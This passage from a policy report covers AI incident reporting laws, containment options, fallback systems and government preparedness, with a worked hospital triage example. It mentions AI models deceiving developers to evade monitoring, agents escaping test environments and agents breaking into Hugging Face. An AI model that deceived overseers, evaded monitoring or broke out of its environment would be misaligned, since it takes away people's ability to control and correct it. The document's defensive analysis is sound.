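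The information needed to see this pattern may be split between organisations. The supplier knows which hospitals use the model but may not learn what happened to their patients, and each hospital knows only its own patients' outcomes. To combine their figures, hospitals must also count missed diagnoses the same way, which is difficult for a condition like sepsis that has several definitions.

A dependency map can help organisations work out whom to ask about a failure. It lists the models, data, cloud services and suppliers behind each service, and what those suppliers depend on. The map might show a hospital that two AI tools it thought were independent use the same base model. If one tool develops a fault, the hospital knows to check the other and warn other users of that model.

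Dependency maps go out of date whenever a supplier changes models, and suppliers may refuse to say what their products are built on. A complete map of critical infrastructure would also help an attacker, so its owners have to restrict who sees it. And a map shows where a failure could spread but not whether one has begun.

Public incident databases record failures that have already happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that it held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. The paper uses more than 200 cases from the database to identify six ways AI causes harm, including failures of human oversight and the use of a working system in an unsuitable setting.

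The database relies on news reports, so it overrepresents striking or topical cases. A rising number of cases may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are more interested in it.

Slow failures are especially likely to be missing from the database. Hoffmann notes that some harms never occur as separate incidents, such as the effect on education when students rely too much on AI. The analysis also counts a harm only if it is directly linked to what the AI system did. Nobody can establish that link for a failure nobody has noticed, so finding no slow failures there is very weak evidence that they are rare.

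AI developers also share information privately through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members exchange information about exploitable weaknesses, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. This could help a company learn of an attack that has already hit a rival. A gradual loss of quality that no attacker caused doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories, although customers who use several companies' models would benefit from hearing about it.

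The slides warn against designing an exchange in which sharing a concern accidentally triggers a legal duty to report it. Companies might then keep early suspicions to themselves, and in a slow failure there may be nothing firmer to share for weeks.

### Auditing the whole chain

An AI service usually has several parts, often from different companies, and each can pass its own test while the combination fails. For example, one tool transcribes a medical consultation and misses a few quiet words. A second tool summarises the transcript and fills the gap with a guess that reads naturally, so the doctor sees no sign that anything is missing. Both tools may score well when tested separately, because the harm comes from the second tool's guess hiding the first tool's mistake.

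Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors should examine such chains directly, and that audits of the whole system should complement tests of individual models. They object that many safety evaluations test a foundation model alone or each component separately, even though the parts of a real service, including the organisations that run it, can reinforce or counteract one another.

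In a hospital, auditors could create a fake patient who mentions an allergy during a recorded consultation, then check whether the allergy reaches the pharmacy's records. This would test every handover along the way, including those between companies.

The main obstacle to auditing a whole chain is the number of combinations. A service with four stages and five possible products at each has 625 versions (5⁴), and any supplier may update its product the week after the audit. Auditors also need access to every company's part of the chain. Neumann and Singh argue convincingly that testing single models leaves a gap, but they propose research directions, not a finished method. Until there is one, auditing the most common combinations would probably find the faults that affect the most people.

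### What companies must report

Four sets of rules matter most for reporting AI incidents in the European Union and the United States. The American rules come from two states and cover only frontier models, which both states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August, but its reach is uncertain |
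| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

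The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to which an AI system contributes directly or indirectly, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is two days for an infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents. According to DATUREX's *Reporting of serious incidents*, providers must report as soon as they find a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

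It is less clear whom Article 73 binds today. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to give companies more time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the main obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These obligations are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists its reporting duty as applying from 2 August 2026.

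The reporting duty has formally begun, but it may have little practical effect yet, because the postponed part of Chapter III includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system and so nothing to report.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires their developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, which start when the developer learns its model was involved.

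California's law is narrower. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

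A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control.

New York copied these definitions but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), that period begins when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports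 that a similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

### A slow failure under each law

Suppose a triage model underestimates how urgently one group of patients needs care, and over two years 60 of them die as a result, spread across 30 hospitals. Each death looks like an ordinary case that went badly. No sudden change marks the beginning of the failure, because the model was slightly wrong from the start.

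Article 73 of the AI Act fits this failure best. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, a single death is enough to require a report, and an indirect contribution by the model counts even if a doctor made the final decision. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider connects the deaths with the model, so it doesn't matter that the failure has no clear start date. But someone still has to make that connection, and the duty to report may not apply in practice to a stand-alone triage model until December 2027.

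The Code of Practice would help only if the triage tool used a general-purpose model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The model's developer would also have to learn that its model was involved, perhaps from a hospital that had bought the tool from another company and didn't know which model it used.

In California and New York, the case would almost certainly not count. The model might not be a frontier model. Even if it were, it helped nobody make a weapon, committed no crime and did not evade anyone's control. The 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, but they happened one at a time in 30 hospitals, so they are hard to describe as a single incident. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm is only weakly related to a model's capability, so laws that select models by computing power will miss much of the harm from simpler systems.

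Both state laws might require a developer to report that a frontier model had spent months deceiving it to avoid monitoring, even if nobody had been hurt. New York's rule is better suited to this kind of slow failure because evidence of deception may build up gradually. If the developer has good reason on day 20 to believe the model is deceiving it, and proves it on day 45, New York's deadline would be day 23. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, so if that means proof, the deadline would be day 60.

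Both states also ask for the date of the incident, which a developer may be unable to give for a slow failure. A better form would ask for the dates of the earliest known sign of trouble and of discovery. Regulators could then measure the detection lag and see whether it was getting shorter.

No company's incident report under any of these laws appears to be public. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's first summary of the reports, with companies' names removed, is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028.

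It is also unclear whether California has received any reports that SB 53 required. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But the office of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether companies had to report that attack or any other incident from the past year (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*).

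A bill Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, concluded that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A lower reporting threshold would capture more sudden failures, but slow ones also call for regular reporting, whether or not there has been an incident. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes close, because it requires providers to monitor how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Legislators could ask the suppliers of widely used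 medical or benefits systems for audited error rates on a similar schedule. Regulators could then plot those figures on a cumulative-sum chart to look for a decline in performance too small for any one hospital or office to notice.

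## How can a failing AI system be stopped while the service keeps running?

An operator can stop a failing AI system and keep the service running if it has already prepared a way to restrict the system and another way to do the work. It can't put off these preparations until it understands the failure. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), published by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Every AI system therefore needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that sets out what to do with the system while the operator looks for the cause.

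In-Q-Tel helped analyse 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. Security teams often plan to lock out an intruder, which doesn't help when the model itself is wrong. Some investigations never isolate a single defect, and Microsoft advises companies not to stall their response while waiting for certainty.

A simple rule shows how much evidence an operator needs before it acts. Let p be the chance that the system is really failing, H the harm a real failure would do if nobody stepped in, and C the harm of stopping the system. Stopping is better when

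pH > C, or p > C ÷ H.

Suppose leaving a failing system running does 100 units of harm (H), and stopping it with no replacement does 40 (C). The operator should stop the system only if it is more than 40% sure the system is failing. If a good fallback reduces C to 5, the threshold falls to 5%. Better fallbacks let operators stop a system much sooner, on weaker evidence.

### Containment options, from mild to severe

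| Option | What it needs in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | A list of everything the system can read, change or spend | The system still has access through an account that nobody listed. |
| Slow the system | A cap on its actions, with exemptions for urgent users | Work piles up, and the remaining answers are still wrong. |
| Require human approval | Enough trained reviewers, with time to check | Reviewers fall behind or approve everything. |
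| Roll back | An earlier version, with its settings, that staff have tested recently | The earlier version has the same fault or no longer fits the systems around it. |
| Isolate | Connections that staff can cut one at a time | Other systems keep using its old outputs. |
| Shut down | A working fallback and someone with authority to act | The fallback can't carry the load, or other services stop too. |

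An operator doesn't have to try these measures in order. If an agent is deleting customer records, cutting its connections straight away makes more sense than slowing it down.

Many organisations would struggle to confirm that limiting their AI agents' permissions had worked, because they don't know what those agents are doing. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's.

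Human reviewers quickly run out of time to approve every action. If an agent proposes 300 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the operator needs ten reviewers. If only 5% of the actions could do serious damage, checking just those takes half of one reviewer's time. But someone has to sort the actions correctly, and automation bias can still lead a reviewer to approve a bad one.

*Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early attempt to set out ways to restrict or shut down the most capable models after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted that most research on catastrophic AI risk dealt with testing before release, with little public work on what to do afterwards. Drawing on cybersecurity, they proposed limits on who could use a model, how often they could use it, what it could do and what it could be used for, with shutdown as the most severe step.

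In one of their invented cases, a developer combines these measures. It raises its limit on customer requests, and some customers build agents that run political sabotage and steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit but exempts emergency services and energy companies it has already approved. It then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting the limit again.

These measures work only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on them. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn users, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. This can also help customers, because they can keep running a downloaded model after its supplier fails or withdraws it.

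An operator can also limit the damage before anything goes wrong. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for dangerous or irreversible actions in critical infrastructure. This means restricting what an AI system may do, what it connects to and how far its mistakes can spread. On a power grid, for example, a model might read sensor data and suggest a switching action. A separate program checks the suggestion against fixed safety limits, and an engineer approves it. With this setup, the engineer can disconnect the model without disconnecting the controls. However, the checks and approval slow the system down, and speed may be the reason the operator wanted AI.

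### How long containment takes

A fast alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it. Thapa and colleagues therefore propose judging protections by detection-to-containment latency, which they measure from the start of unsafe behaviour until the operator has made the situation safe. For a slow failure, the detection lag will make up nearly all of that time. For a sudden one, the steps after detection may matter more. These times are invented:

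| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects a problem. | 2 |
| Staff confirm that the alert is real. | 10 |
| They work out what it means. | 15 |
| They reach someone with authority to act. | 20 |
| That person decides. | 30 |
| Staff restrict the system. | 5 |
| They check that the restriction worked. | 15 |
| Total | 97 |

Letting the engineer on duty restrict the system could save up to 50 minutes, while a monitor twice as fast would save one. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker on the line pause production. Amazon has adopted the idea in customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects.

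The authority to restrict a failing system is harder to arrange when several companies share the system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers may never learn about those weaknesses. Often another company adapts the model before it reaches the customer. Contracts therefore need to settle who may restrict the system and who must warn whom. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to explicitly allow developers to restrict a model in an emergency, and to require customers in safety-critical work to have fallback plans.

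### Circuit breakers and false trips

A circuit breaker restricts a system automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. In software, it typically blocks requests for a set time, then lets a few through as a test. It restores service if these succeed and blocks requests again if they fail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic breakers for accidental loss of control, when people may be too slow, and progressively stronger measures when an AI system is working against its operators.

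Breakers also trip when nothing is wrong. Suppose one checks the error rate every minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With 1,440 minutes in a day, it will trip falsely about 1.4 times a day. If it trips only after two bad readings in a row, and the readings are independent, the rate falls to

1,440 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0014 a day,

or about once in two years. A real failure then runs for one more minute. In practice, bad readings cluster, because a busy hour or a poor network connection can distort many of them, so false trips will be more common than this.

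False trips interrupt the service, and staff who have seen many of them may raise the limit or switch the breaker off. Thapa and colleagues also warn that automatic protections close to one another can make a disturbance worse when each reacts to the other. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic pause steadied the futures market, but many firms' trading programs stopped at once, which made the fall in share prices worse.

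A circuit breaker that counted failed requests would not have tripped during Claude's faults in 2025, because the servers kept returning answers. For slow failures, it is better to use a measure that adds up small deviations over time, such as a cumulative-sum chart, and alerts a person who can choose a proportionate response.

### When stopping the system starts a cascade

Stopping an AI system passes its work to something else, which may then fail. Suppose an AI system answers 900 calls an hour for a city's health line, while staff answer another 100 and could handle 250 in total. If the city switches the AI off, all 1,000 calls go to staff, and the queue grows by 750 an hour. Staff could safely take over only 150 of the AI's calls, or one in six. To switch it off completely, the city would have to handle the remaining 750 another way, perhaps with recorded advice for simple questions.

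Stopping an AI system can also cause failures in software that depends on its output. If a scheduling program receives no urgency score and treats the blank as zero, it will treat every patient as non-urgent. Machines can also stop in the wrong place. Waymo paused its fleet during the San Francisco blackout, but people still had to retrieve many of the cars by hand.

O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to get harder as customers came to depend on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many other services to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that a hospital or power company uses could lead to deaths. A developer that acts cautiously may lose customers to rivals, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested that regulation, industry standards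 or financial incentives might have to offset this commercial pressure.

An operator can reduce the danger by moving dependent services to their fallbacks before switching off the model, starting with those where an interruption would do the most harm. This takes longer than switching the model off immediately, so it suits a model whose outputs are slightly wrong better than an agent that is destroying data.

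### What can take over?

| Fallback | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Older version of the system | A recent update caused the fault. | It won't help if the fault is older or conditions have changed. |
| Another supplier's model | The first supplier has failed. | It may share a cloud provider or make the same mistakes. |
| Fixed rules | Staff can write down the most important decisions. | They handle unusual cases badly. |
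| Manual work | Each case needs judgement and volumes are modest. | It needs people who still have the skill. |
| Reduced service | Some of the work can wait. | People with less urgent needs may wait a long time. |

Rolling back to an earlier version can be fast. In Cloudflare's outage, engineers took nearly three hours to identify the faulty file, but then restored an earlier one in minutes. Rollback is less promising for a slow failure, because engineers may not know which version last worked properly, or whether any version did.

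A second supplier may fail at the same time as the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026, according to *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026). A business with contracts for all three could have had no working model for part of that time. It could have avoided depending on these suppliers by running a smaller model on its own computers, though that model might have done the work less well.

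Public figures on the cost of switching are scarce, but a business can estimate whether a second supplier is worthwhile. Suppose the main model fails for ten hours a year, each hour costs the business $20,000, and the second model works during 80% of those hours. It saves

10 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $160,000

a year. That easily justifies spending $50,000 a year to keep the second model tested and ready. If an hour's outage costs only $4,000, the saving is $32,000 and the business would do better to wait out the failure.

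Manual work fails differently as a backup, because people can lose the necessary skills or never learn them. PocketOS's customers got by because they still had payment records and staff who could work from them. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that if employers expect permanent automation soon, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Price proposes keeping a reserve of such workers. Individual employers may spend too little on one, since each would rather hire trained people from another employer's reserve when its own system fails.

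Sometimes it is better not to depend on the AI at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where limiting AI's role may be safer than planning a fallback.

### Putting things right

Containment stops new harm but doesn't correct the wrong decisions already made. If the operator kept each case's inputs, it can run them through a corrected system and see which decisions change. Staff should begin with harm they can still prevent, so a patient whose treatment is overdue should come before one who paid too much for a visit last year.

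The corrected system may have its own blind spots, so staff also need to check a random sample of cases where the answer didn't change. If they find no errors among n cases, the true error rate is probably below

3 ÷ n,

with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 cases suggests a rate below 1%, which could still mean 10,000 errors among a million decisions.

Wrong outputs may also have spread into other records, the documents an AI assistant searches, or the training data for its next version. Thapa and colleagues therefore want investigators to examine prompts, data sources and tool permissions as well as the model. Staff should copy everything before they clean it, because investigators will need the evidence. In medical and legal records, marking an entry as wrong is usually better than deleting it, since a later reader may need to know why a doctor or judge acted as they did.

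A repaired system should return in stages. It can first run in shadow mode, where staff compare its answers with their own but nobody acts on them. It can then handle a small share of cases, and more if the results stay good. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to vaccine trials that companies paused in 2020 after participants fell ill. An independent board can recommend that such a trial restart, stay stopped or resume slowly with extra tests, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could fully resume one trial. Outside review makes a hasty restart less likely, but it keeps the fallback in use for longer.

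The operator also owes redress to the people its system harmed. If it waits for complaints, it will miss people who never learned that an AI system was involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme even made people disprove their debts themselves. An operator with good records can contact people before they complain. A flat payment reaches them quickly but is too small for anyone badly harmed, while assessing each case can take years. The operator could offer an early flat payment and let people claim more later.

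Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible, while recognising that developers and other suppliers contributed to the risk. The organisation can then pay the people harmed promptly and recover some of the money from its suppliers afterwards. Otherwise, those people may have to wait while the companies argue about who was at fault.

### What Carnegie recommends and financial law requires

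In their Carnegie report of December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues urge federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations to act immediately and manage AI in critical infrastructure with established methods for introducing new technology safely. They argue that the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of making systems resilient, but that the opportunity won't last. Acting early also makes fallbacks less expensive, because a utility that still has experienced control-room staff only has to keep them in practice rather than train replacements from scratch.

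The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and investment firms to withstand, respond to and recover from technology disruptions (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Article 28 requires them to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service (European Union, 2022). They must identify alternatives, write plans for moving their data, and test and review those plans.

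Leaving a supplier takes time, so contracts must also provide a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working. *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), from the compliance company Orbiq, explains that the length of this period depends on how complex the service is, and that tests must consider unexpected and lasting interruptions. An exit plan helps a bank replace an unreliable supplier over several months, but the bank also needs a fallback that works within minutes if the supplier's model fails.

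European regulators also supervise the largest suppliers directly. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the regulators have designated 19 companies as critical under DORA. The UK began similar oversight of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

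The British rules require these suppliers to rehearse severe but plausible disruptions and to prepare for the end of a service. According to Conventus Law, a supplier without a suitable testing programme has 12 months from designation to run its first tests. For the first four suppliers designated, that deadline falls in July 2027. The rules also suit slow failures well, because the FCA (2024) defines disruption to include a fall in quality and a service that doesn't perform as intended. A model that gave worse answers for weeks could therefore count as a disruption even if it never went offline.

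However, the first four suppliers on the British list are cloud and technology companies, and none is mainly an AI developer. A fault in OpenAI's own software could therefore start outside the listed companies and still affect the many financial firms that use its models.

### An invented hospital, from alarm to restart

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, divides the response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, recovery, and post-incident review. The fictional hospital below goes through the same phases.

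A hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day, 50 of whom arrive by ambulance. An AI model from an outside supplier rates how urgently each patient needs care, and nurses usually accept the rating. One Monday, a cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm because the model has underrated the urgency of patients over 75 for the past 180 days.

| Time since alarm | What happens | What the hospital had prepared |
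|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Nurses recheck everyone in the waiting room. | A rule that waiting patients come before the investigation |
| 1 hour | The nurse in charge hides the model's ratings for patients over 75. | Authority to restrict the model without a manager's approval |
| 6 hours | Staff find two younger patients with the same problem, and the nurse in charge switches the model off. | A written checklist for rating patients, which nurses practise every month |
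| Same day | The hospital saves its records and warns the supplier and nearby hospitals that use the model. | A dependency map and a contact list |
| Day 2 | Staff test an older version of the model and reject it. | 500 past cases with ratings that doctors have agreed |
| Day 12 | The supplier finds the cause. | Stored inputs and outputs for every patient |
| Days 21 to 34 | A corrected model runs in shadow mode. | Software that can hide ratings from nurses |
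| Days 35 to 41 | Nurses see the model's rating only after recording their own. | A limit on disagreements that triggers another shutdown |
| Day 42 | The model returns to normal use. | Continued random checks |

The cause turns out to be a new ambulance service form that recorded temperatures in a different field. The model treated a missing temperature as normal, so it underrated people with fevers. The older version of the model did the same, so rolling back would have failed. Patients over 75 stood out only because they came by ambulance more often, so the first restriction was too narrow.

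When the hospital runs the corrected model on all 36,000 visits from those 180 days, the model gives 900 patients a more urgent rating, or five a day. If the hospital had kept using the original model until the supplier found the cause on day 12, it would have underrated about 60 more people.

Rating patients by hand takes six extra minutes per patient, or 20 nursing hours a day. Over six weeks that is 840 hours, or about $50,000 at $60 an hour. The hospital brings in reserve nurses and sends patients with minor injuries to a nearby clinic. Nurses enter their ratings in the field that the model used to fill, because the hospital's bed-planning software would treat a blank rating as "not urgent".

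Doctors spend 300 hours reviewing the 900 records and conclude that the delay probably harmed 60 patients. They also check 300 of the other 35,100 visits and find no errors, but they could still have missed as many as about 350 cases. To rule out more than 35, they would have to read 3,000 records, which would take another 1,000 hours. The hospital instead looks for patients who died, went into intensive care or came back within three days, and reviews those records first.

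It writes to all 900 patients or their families and offers treatment and compensation to the 60 without waiting for them to make a claim. It also sends corrections to family doctors who received the wrong ratings and tells the supplier not to train on those ratings.

In shadow mode, the corrected model rates 700 ambulance patients without a serious mistake. Its true rate of serious mistakes for ambulance patients is therefore probably below 0.43% (3 ÷ 700), compared with 10% during the failure.

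The hospital's final change is to count missing measurements every day. On the day the ambulance service introduced its new form, the share of patients without a recorded temperature jumped from almost none to about a quarter. An alert on that share would have revealed the problem within a day.

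## What have governments planned and rehearsed?

Governments have planned mainly for attacks on AI systems and for their misuse. Plans for AI that malfunctions without an attacker are less advanced. The main published exercises all simulated a fast-moving crisis rather than a slow failure.

### American guidance

In 2024, CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government and from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia spent four hours practising how to share information and coordinate after a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. CISA used the exercise to help develop a playbook for such incidents, and planned a second one with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

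The federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan was broader because it also covered systems that simply fail. It told NIST, the national standards agency, to work with industry to include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams.

NIST held a workshop on this task on 14 May 2026. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident and a separate line of work for each.

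| | Attack on AI | Misuse or malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | It is the target. | It causes or contributes to the harm. |
| What counts as an incident | Someone without authority endangers the system or its data, or is about to. | The development, use or malfunction of AI has caused harm. |
| Examples | Stolen models, poisoned training data | Help with a crime, invented facts, failures in running infrastructure |
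| What NIST plans | Updates to its cybersecurity guidance | New recommendations, mainly on harm to national security and public safety |

Under these working definitions, an attack counts as soon as danger is imminent, but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. A triage model that has become less accurate but hasn't yet hurt anyone would not qualify, although that is the best time to act. The focus on national security and public safety might also exclude a scheme like Robodebt, which harmed people mainly through unlawful debts.

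The categories also depend on the cause, which may be unknown at first. In the earlier example of an AI assistant on a power grid, the engineer sees the same bad advice whether an attacker corrupted a manual or its author made a mistake. Both sets of guidance should therefore begin with the same containment steps and address the cause later.

Some incidents fit both categories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI caused the harm, and Hugging Face had to respond to it as a cyberattack. According to NIST's agenda, a Hugging Face representative had sat on the workshop's panel about responsibility for AI agents two months earlier.

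NIST does not appear to have published finished guidance on misuse and malfunctions since the workshop. Its main guide to incident response covers cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson explained in a workshop talk, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). NIST revised that guide in 2025, 13 years after the previous revision. In December 2025 it also released a preliminary draft on managing AI's cybersecurity risks, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. For now, an organisation whose model gets worse without obvious signs has to adapt advice written for cybersecurity incidents or use private guides such as In-Q-Tel's.

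### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other named members head the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, or oversee technology at the Pentagon, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

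The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the president's science advisers will assess AI's risks in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
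- control of AI models and accountability for them.

Pentagon official Emil Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that new laws or rules did not come up at the first meeting.

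After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other companies disclosed several more cases of agents escaping their test environments, often weeks or months after the event. Independent researchers had found some of them first (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). A reporting system can shorten the delay between a company learning of an incident and telling the government, but it can't reveal a fault that the company has missed.

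In November, the task force also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. But Constantin reported that a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, companies may become more cautious about sharing warnings just as the government asks for more of them.

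*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which ran the 2024 exercise, had no visible role in the task force when the White House announced it. The task force may therefore have to build its own relationships with infrastructure companies, even though CISA already has them.

### China's emergency system

China has added AI to an emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs mass monitoring and prevention. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as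 a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes and not just faulty software.

A national standards committee, TC260, followed in September 2025 with a response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers cyberattacks generated by AI, tampering with models and many other problems. Its four phases come from China's general law on emergencies:

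1. Prevention and preparedness. Companies invest in preparations before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning. Automated systems check what goes into and comes out of a model in real time.
3. Response and rescue. Companies act quickly on the emergencies they find.
4. Recovery and reconstruction. Companies review how well they responded.

Continuous monitoring could help catch a slow failure if companies track the quality of answers as well as forbidden content and signs of attack. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's AI rules as a whole still deal mainly with content and security. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and to commit in advance to safeguards for each level of capability.

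This proposal would strengthen the first two phases more than the last two. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. The proposal would also do little to prevent harm from ordinary models used for important tasks. A mediocre triage model can't help anyone build a weapon, so it would pass every test for dangerous capabilities, but it could still harm thousands of patients.

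### Europe's plans

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness. Its commitments bind companies and don't settle what governments should do if one model fails in several countries at once. The code sets deadlines for incident reports and commits developers to define levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that no model has yet reached. Developers must also estimate when their models will pass the highest level, which gives authorities time to prepare.

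There is less public information about the United Kingdom's plans. Its National Cyber Security Centre plays a central role in cyber crises and would probably help lead the response to an AI-enabled attack. It is less clear who would lead the response if a medical model used across the country had been giving slightly wrong results for a year. Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined gaps in how the government handles the risk of losing control of AI.

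### What officials did in a simulated crisis

The UK's AI Security Institute also worked with the research organisation RAND Europe and the Canadian AI institute Mila to develop three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members and discussed a fictional crisis in two rounds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results.

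In the first round, criminals were using an advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer deprive the criminals of such a tool.

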